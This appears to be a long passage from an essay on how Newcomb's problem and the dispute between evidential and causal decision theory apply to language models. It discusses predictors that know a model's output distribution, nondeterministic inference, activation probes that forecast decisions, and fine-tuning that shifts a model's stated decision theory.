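Training stopped after 70 steps, when the model had converged. Its answers to more abstract questions had also changed. Over 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 24 of 130 questions from the 2024 dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues, the model switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it switched the other way. Seven of the 24 involved a predictor, although none of the training prompts mentioned Newcomb's problem or decision theory.

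This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but weak evidence about how often it does. The experimenters trained one model on prompts chosen to make the effect easy to produce, and they think developers are very unlikely to train on such prompts. They also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, and both named functional decision theory in all 100 answers. No published experiment seems to have tested the contrast directly by training the same language model against both an independent draw and a predictor that knows its sample.

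### How a learner could find the best mix

A learner could instead test whole policies. It might play several hundred rounds at p = 0, several hundred at p = 0.1 and so on, then keep the policy with the highest average reward. The predictor must respond to each policy during its test. This search finds p = 1 whether the predictor uses an independent draw or the actual sample, because the averages are the same. It also needs less data than comparing acts at a fixed p. Policies with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 differ by an average of $99,900 per round, so about 190 rounds of each would usually be enough to tell which is better.

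Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners which assign values to policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested an agent that compares policies in a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the right choice at those accuracies. Because the agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, the test shows that comparing policies gives the right answer but doesn't show that an agent can learn it.

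A search that improves a policy by small steps can still fail. If the predictor fills the box only when p is above one half, a learner that starts at p = 0.3 earns slightly more by lowering p, and small steps take it to p = 0. Under Nozick's rule, the search has to try exactly p = 1 to succeed. Testing widely separated policies avoids the problem when there is only one number to adjust, but a language model has billions of weights, too many to cover this way. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for environments like Mandal and colleagues' aim only for stable policies, and seeks a method that reaches the optimal policy.

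When the predictor runs a copy of the learner, the same update rule gives a simpler remedy. The learner can reinforce the copy's act as well as its own, using the real chooser's reward for both. One-boxing by the copy adds $1,000,000 to that reward, and one-boxing by the real chooser subtracts $1,000. The combined effect on p is proportional to $999,000, which is the rate at which the average payoff rises with p, so learning now raises p towards 1. The CDT agent who thought she might be the copy took one box for much the same reason. The equivalent in Kimi's training would be to credit each response with the points it gives its opponent. A response that cooperates would then lose one point and gain two, so training would favour cooperating.

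## Does predicting a model's output distribution still make a Newcomb problem?

Suppose a predictor knows the probability p that a language model takes one box, say 90 percent, but can't tell what it will do in the next run. Whether the model faces a Newcomb problem depends on whether it knows p too. If it does, its act is no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes. If it doesn't, its act is evidence about p and therefore about the box, so EDT can recommend taking one box while CDT still recommends two. The theories can also disagree about which p the model should adopt, although it is doubtful that a model ever chooses its p.

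### What an observer can forecast

Anyone with a language model's weights can copy the model and run it, which nobody can do with a person. But many observers have only part of the information that determines the model's answer, and this limits what they can predict.

| What the observer has | What it can forecast |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompt, decoder settings, the random number generator's state and identical arithmetic | The sample |
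| Weights, prompt and decoder settings | The output distribution, exactly for a one-token answer and by estimation for long reasoning |
| The same, plus the text written so far in this run | The distribution of answers from that point on |
| Answers from other runs | An estimate of the distribution from independent samples |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activations | A noisy estimate |

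Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain why knowing the model, its text and its generator state is enough to forecast the sample. Two copies that share all three compute the same probabilities, draw the same pseudorandom number and pick the same token. Their updated text and generator states also match, so they pick the same next token, and so on until the answer is complete. An observer without the generator state can give only a distribution.

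Neal makes a similar point about digital participants in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could copy such a participant, run the copy on a faster computer and learn its choice before the original began to deliberate. The environment would have to be artificial too, because outside input, such as live video, could make the copy and the original diverge. Neal sets this case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how humans should decide, and he isn't sure that the right decision for an AI is the same.

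### Why identical runs can differ

Identical arithmetic is harder to arrange than it sounds, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each step rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010.

A server usually processes several users' prompts in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may share a batch with different requests each time, which slightly changes the numbers the model computes. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher. The same prompt can therefore get different answers even at temperature zero, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

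This involves no random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal report an argument by Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the hardware can give the same result every time for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their requests end up in. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. It also describes systems that produce identical outputs whatever the batch, so a predictor that controls the server could avoid the problem by using one.

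*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that small changes in the token probabilities can change the sampled text at higher temperatures. If rounding changed the chosen token once in 10,000 draws, a 5,000-token reasoning text would contain at least one change about 39 percent of the time. Most changes probably wouldn't affect the final answer, since only a few tokens usually matter to it, but a predictor with the right seed could still be wrong occasionally.

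### Estimating the distribution

If the model answers Newcomb's problem with a single token, an observer with the weights can calculate p exactly by running the model once, reading the probabilities of "one" and "both", and adjusting them for the temperature and other decoder settings.

When the model writes out its reasoning, the observer must consider every text it might write. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes the exact calculation. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. The observer then adds the probabilities of all the responses with the same meaning, in this case that the model takes one box.

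Nobody can carry out this sum for long texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only 20 tokens. So the observer has to run the model repeatedly and count the answers. If p is 0.7, then 1,000 runs will usually give an estimate within three percentage points.

So for long reasoning, having the weights is not much better than having many outputs. But an observer who sees only outputs may find it harder to tell where a run could have gone differently. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) looks for these places by generating 20 continuations from each position in a text. Anthropic's interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, so the paper can only estimate indirectly how likely each branch was.

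### Reading a decision before the reasoning

A predictor might try to find the decision inside the model before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried this with decisions about whether to call a tool. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of prompts.

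The probe could already distinguish the two decisions just before the first reasoning token. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90 percent of the time, and more than 95 percent of the time in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set. The probe became less reliable early in the reasoning and was almost perfect at the end. Its readings before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

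But this doesn't show that the probe can predict a random draw. Before the model samples its first token, its activations depend only on the weights and the prompt, apart from rounding, so they are the same in every run and can't contain information about later draws. If a model takes one box in 70 percent of runs on some prompt, no probe that reads its activations before the reasoning starts can have a long-run accuracy above 70 percent on that prompt.

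The probe could do well because some prompts asked for things that the available tools could do and others didn't. Its success suggests that one decision was much more likely than the other on most prompts, which is useful evidence about p but not about the sample.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the activations to push the models towards or away from calling a tool. For GLM-Z1-9B, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 79 of 100 decisions on one set of prompts, but the strongest push away changed 11 of 100 on the other set. They kept changing the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the early activations alone contribute.

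A probe may also pick up something other than the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) randomizes whether "yes" is option A or B, so that a probe for the answer can't succeed just by detecting a preference for a letter. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a probe might find information about future options because the model represents the situation, or because the probe has learned to work out the answer itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found signs that activations also encode correct continuations that the model doesn't take. So a probe may find information about one-boxing in the activations of a model that goes on to take both boxes.

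### When the model knows its own p

Neal's example of two groups, whose members take one box with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, applies directly to language models. If a predictor knows a model's probability p of taking one box but can't foresee which choice will be sampled, it fills the box when p = 0.8 and leaves it empty when p = 0.2.

A model that knows its own p and the predictor's rule can therefore infer what is in the box, and EDT agrees with CDT that it should take both. As with Neal's participant, p screens off the sampled act from the box:

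P(full, given p and the act) = P(full, given p).

The Alignment Forum post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* gives a general version of this argument. In its causal diagram, the agent's mix is the only direct cause of its act. The prediction may share causes with the mix, but it has no connection to the random draw. An agent that is certain of its mix therefore learns nothing about the prediction from its act, so CDT and EDT assign the same value to each act and both recommend taking two boxes.

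This argument fails if the predictor has the generator's state, because the state then affects both the box and the act. One-boxing is then evidence that the box is full, even if the model is certain of its p. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, abramdemski (2018) says the assumption that randomization succeeds is the hardest part of the argument to accept. The earlier post also opens with doubts its author had later, because its diagrams can't represent problems like the letter about termites.

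Knowing p is also not enough if the predictor has seen part of the run. The model from the earlier example starts 60 percent of its runs by discussing the predictor's record. It takes one box in 95 percent of those runs and 10 percent of the others, so its overall p is 0.61. Suppose the predictor reads the opening, fills the box if the model has discussed the record, and lets the model continue. If the model knows only its overall p, one-boxing has an expected value of about $934,000 under EDT, and two-boxing about $78,000.

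The model could see its own opening too, but it would also need information about how runs with that opening tend to end. Its act stops being evidence about what is in the box only if the model has all the information the predictor had that bears on the act.

### A known p may not be stable

A model that follows EDT and is given its probability p = 0.8 of taking only the opaque box would take both boxes every time. But then p would be zero, and a predictor with access to that value would leave the opaque box empty. Neal's participant avoids this problem because she has already chosen her probabilities and lets a random draw decide.

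This also makes it risky to tell a model its p. Suppose a developer correctly measures p as 0.8 and adds this figure to the prompt. Adding it changes the prompt, which may change the p that the model needs to know. If the model reasons that the box must be full and takes both boxes, a predictor that examined it with the new prompt will have foreseen this and left that box empty.

### When the model doesn't know its own p

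A model normally can't learn its p directly, because each run has access only to its own text. Suppose it assigns 50% probability to p being 0.9 and 50% to p being 0.1. The predictor knows the true value and fills the box only if p is 0.9.

If the model takes one box, the probability that its p is 0.9 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 given that the model takes only that box, and 0.1 given that it takes both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, as in the original problem with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. Under CDT, the probability that the box is full is one-half whatever the model does, so CDT recommends taking both. The theories disagree again, even though the predictor has no information about the draw.

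The table shows how EDT's values depend on what the agent and the predictor each know. The independent draw is the kind of forecast that *How to formalize predictors* recommends.

| What determines whether the box is full | What the model knows | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual sample | p is 0.9 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Whether p is above one half | p is 0.9 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
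| Whether p is above one half | p is 0.9 or 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| One independent draw | p is 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| One independent draw | p is 0.9 or 0.1 | $820,000 | $181,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes in every row if the model is certain that its run isn't one of the predictor's tests. But if the model reasons at length, a predictor usually has to run it to estimate p. If the model can't tell a test from the real choice, CDT may recommend taking only one box, for the same reason it may when a predictor runs copies of a person.

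### How much self-knowledge is enough?

EDT switches to recommending two boxes only when the model is almost certain of its p. Suppose p is either 0.9 or 0.1 and the model is 99 percent sure that it is 0.9. The probability that p is 0.9 drops to about 92 percent if the model takes both boxes, while it stays close to 100 percent if the model takes one. That difference is worth about $82,000, far more than the $1,000 in the transparent box. In this example, EDT recommends two boxes only if the model gives p = 0.1 a probability below about one in 8,900.

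A record of earlier answers could give a model this much confidence. Suppose the model starts by treating every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the predictor fills the box if p is above one half. With no record, EDT values one-boxing at $750,000 and two-boxing at $251,000. If the model learns that it took one box in all 12 earlier runs, EDT recommends taking both boxes. The 12 answers leave so little doubt that the box is full that the model's next choice adds hardly any evidence. But as with a measured p, showing the model the record changes the prompt, so the earlier answers may be a poor guide to what it will do now.

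### A population with one forecast

Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem with the same mathematical structure. The predictor makes a single forecast for everybody, based on whether most of the population takes one box. Each participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. If she considers herself typical, her choice is evidence about the majority, and EDT recommends taking one box when R is 0.9.

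In this problem, people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, because everybody's opaque box has the same contents. Neal therefore thinks one-boxers can't ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Similarly, if the predictor fills the box according to p, runs of the same language model that take both boxes earn $1,000 more than runs that take one, whatever p is.

A defender of EDT could reply that the model doesn't know which p it has. If we take many models, half with a p of 0.9 and half with a p of 0.1, the box contains the million in 90 percent of the one-boxing runs but only 10 percent of the two-boxing runs. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first holds the model fixed, so we can't choose between them unless we've already decided whether to treat the box's contents as fixed.

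Neal also discusses whether you should pay to learn what the prediction was based on. Suppose that, after the prediction, the model unexpectedly gets a chance to look up its p for free. EDT would recommend taking two boxes whatever value the model found. If looking is no evidence about p, then by EDT's calculation looking is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Taking one box without looking is worth $900,000, so EDT recommends not looking.

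Neal thinks that if you would take both boxes whatever you learned, you should take both now. He quotes Arif Ahmed's reply that you face different problems before and after you learn the information, because your act is evidence about the box only before you have that information. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it means that an EDT model should turn down free and accurate information about itself.

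### A Newcomb problem about the mix

So far, the model has been choosing an act. If it can choose p instead, EDT and CDT may disagree even when it will know p exactly afterwards. *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* concedes that its conclusion wouldn't hold if the agent compared mixed strategies instead of acts.

Let F(p) again be the probability that the box is full for an agent with mix p. Suppose that the predictor has already foreseen which mix the agent will choose. CDT still recommends p = 0. EDT prefers some other p to zero if

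1,000,000F(p) + 1,000(1 − p) > 1,000,000F(0) + 1,000,

which simplifies to

F(p) − F(0) > p/1,000.

The theories therefore disagree if some mix raises the chance of a full box by more than a thousandth of p. Under the proportional rule, every mix above zero meets this condition. If the predictor fills the box only when p is above one half, every mix above one half meets it. If the predictor ignores p, both theories recommend p = 0 and there is no Newcomb problem.

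A very noisy predictor can have the same effect as one that ignores p. Suppose a probe is so unreliable that the chance of a full box rises steadily from 50 percent at p = 0 to only 50.04 percent at p = 1. EDT then recommends p = 0. If the chance rose to 51 percent, EDT would recommend p = 1. A predictor therefore needs very little information about p, and none about the draw, to create a Newcomb problem about the mix.

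Once the agent has settled on a p above zero, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the draw is. An agent that chose p = 0.8 using EDT will therefore follow its draw only if it can't reconsider or has some reason to stick to its plan.

### Does a model ever choose its p?

One objection is that a language model only writes some reasoning and an answer, and doesn't choose p. Its weights, prompt and decoder settings fixed p before the run began, and nothing in the run can change it. If so, no agent faces the Newcomb problem about the mix.

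One reply is that the model's reasoning can choose a mix. For example, a run might decide to one-box with probability 3/4 and use a random number tool to do so. But the choice of mix also depends on sampling. Suppose a model decides to one-box with certainty in 80 percent of runs and to two-box with certainty in the other 20 percent. Its overall p is 0.8, so a predictor that knows only its output distribution fills the box for every run. If the model knows this, deciding to two-box is no evidence that the box is empty, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

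If a model knows its output distribution, a predictor can create a Newcomb problem about the mix only by foreseeing which mix this particular run will choose. It could do so if it had the random seed for the model's reasoning. If the tool's random numbers came from radioactive decay, the predictor would then know that this run will settle on 3/4, but not which act will follow. This is possible, but the predictor needs much more than the output distribution.

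The other reply is that training determined p. In Kovařík and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob, Bob chooses the robot's mix and the robot only draws from it. A developer who trains a model to have a certain p is in Bob's position. If the predictor examines the model after training, the developer's choice of p can affect the prediction. EDT and CDT therefore agree about that choice, as they do about Bob's, so neither the developer nor Bob faces a Newcomb problem.

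That changes if the predictor makes its forecast before the training. It might know the developer well enough to foresee which p she will aim for, and fill the box before she starts. Her choice of p is then evidence about the box but can't affect it. EDT recommends that she train the model to take one box under the proportional rule, and CDT recommends that she train it to take both. The developer, rather than the model, therefore faces a Newcomb problem about which p to choose.

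The objection is therefore right about most runs of most models, which can't choose their p. But a run can still reason about whether to take one box or two, so the objection doesn't affect that choice. As long as the run doesn't know its p, finding an argument convincing is also evidence about what the model's other runs will do. A run that is persuaded to take one box has some reason to think that most of the others are too, and so that the box is full.
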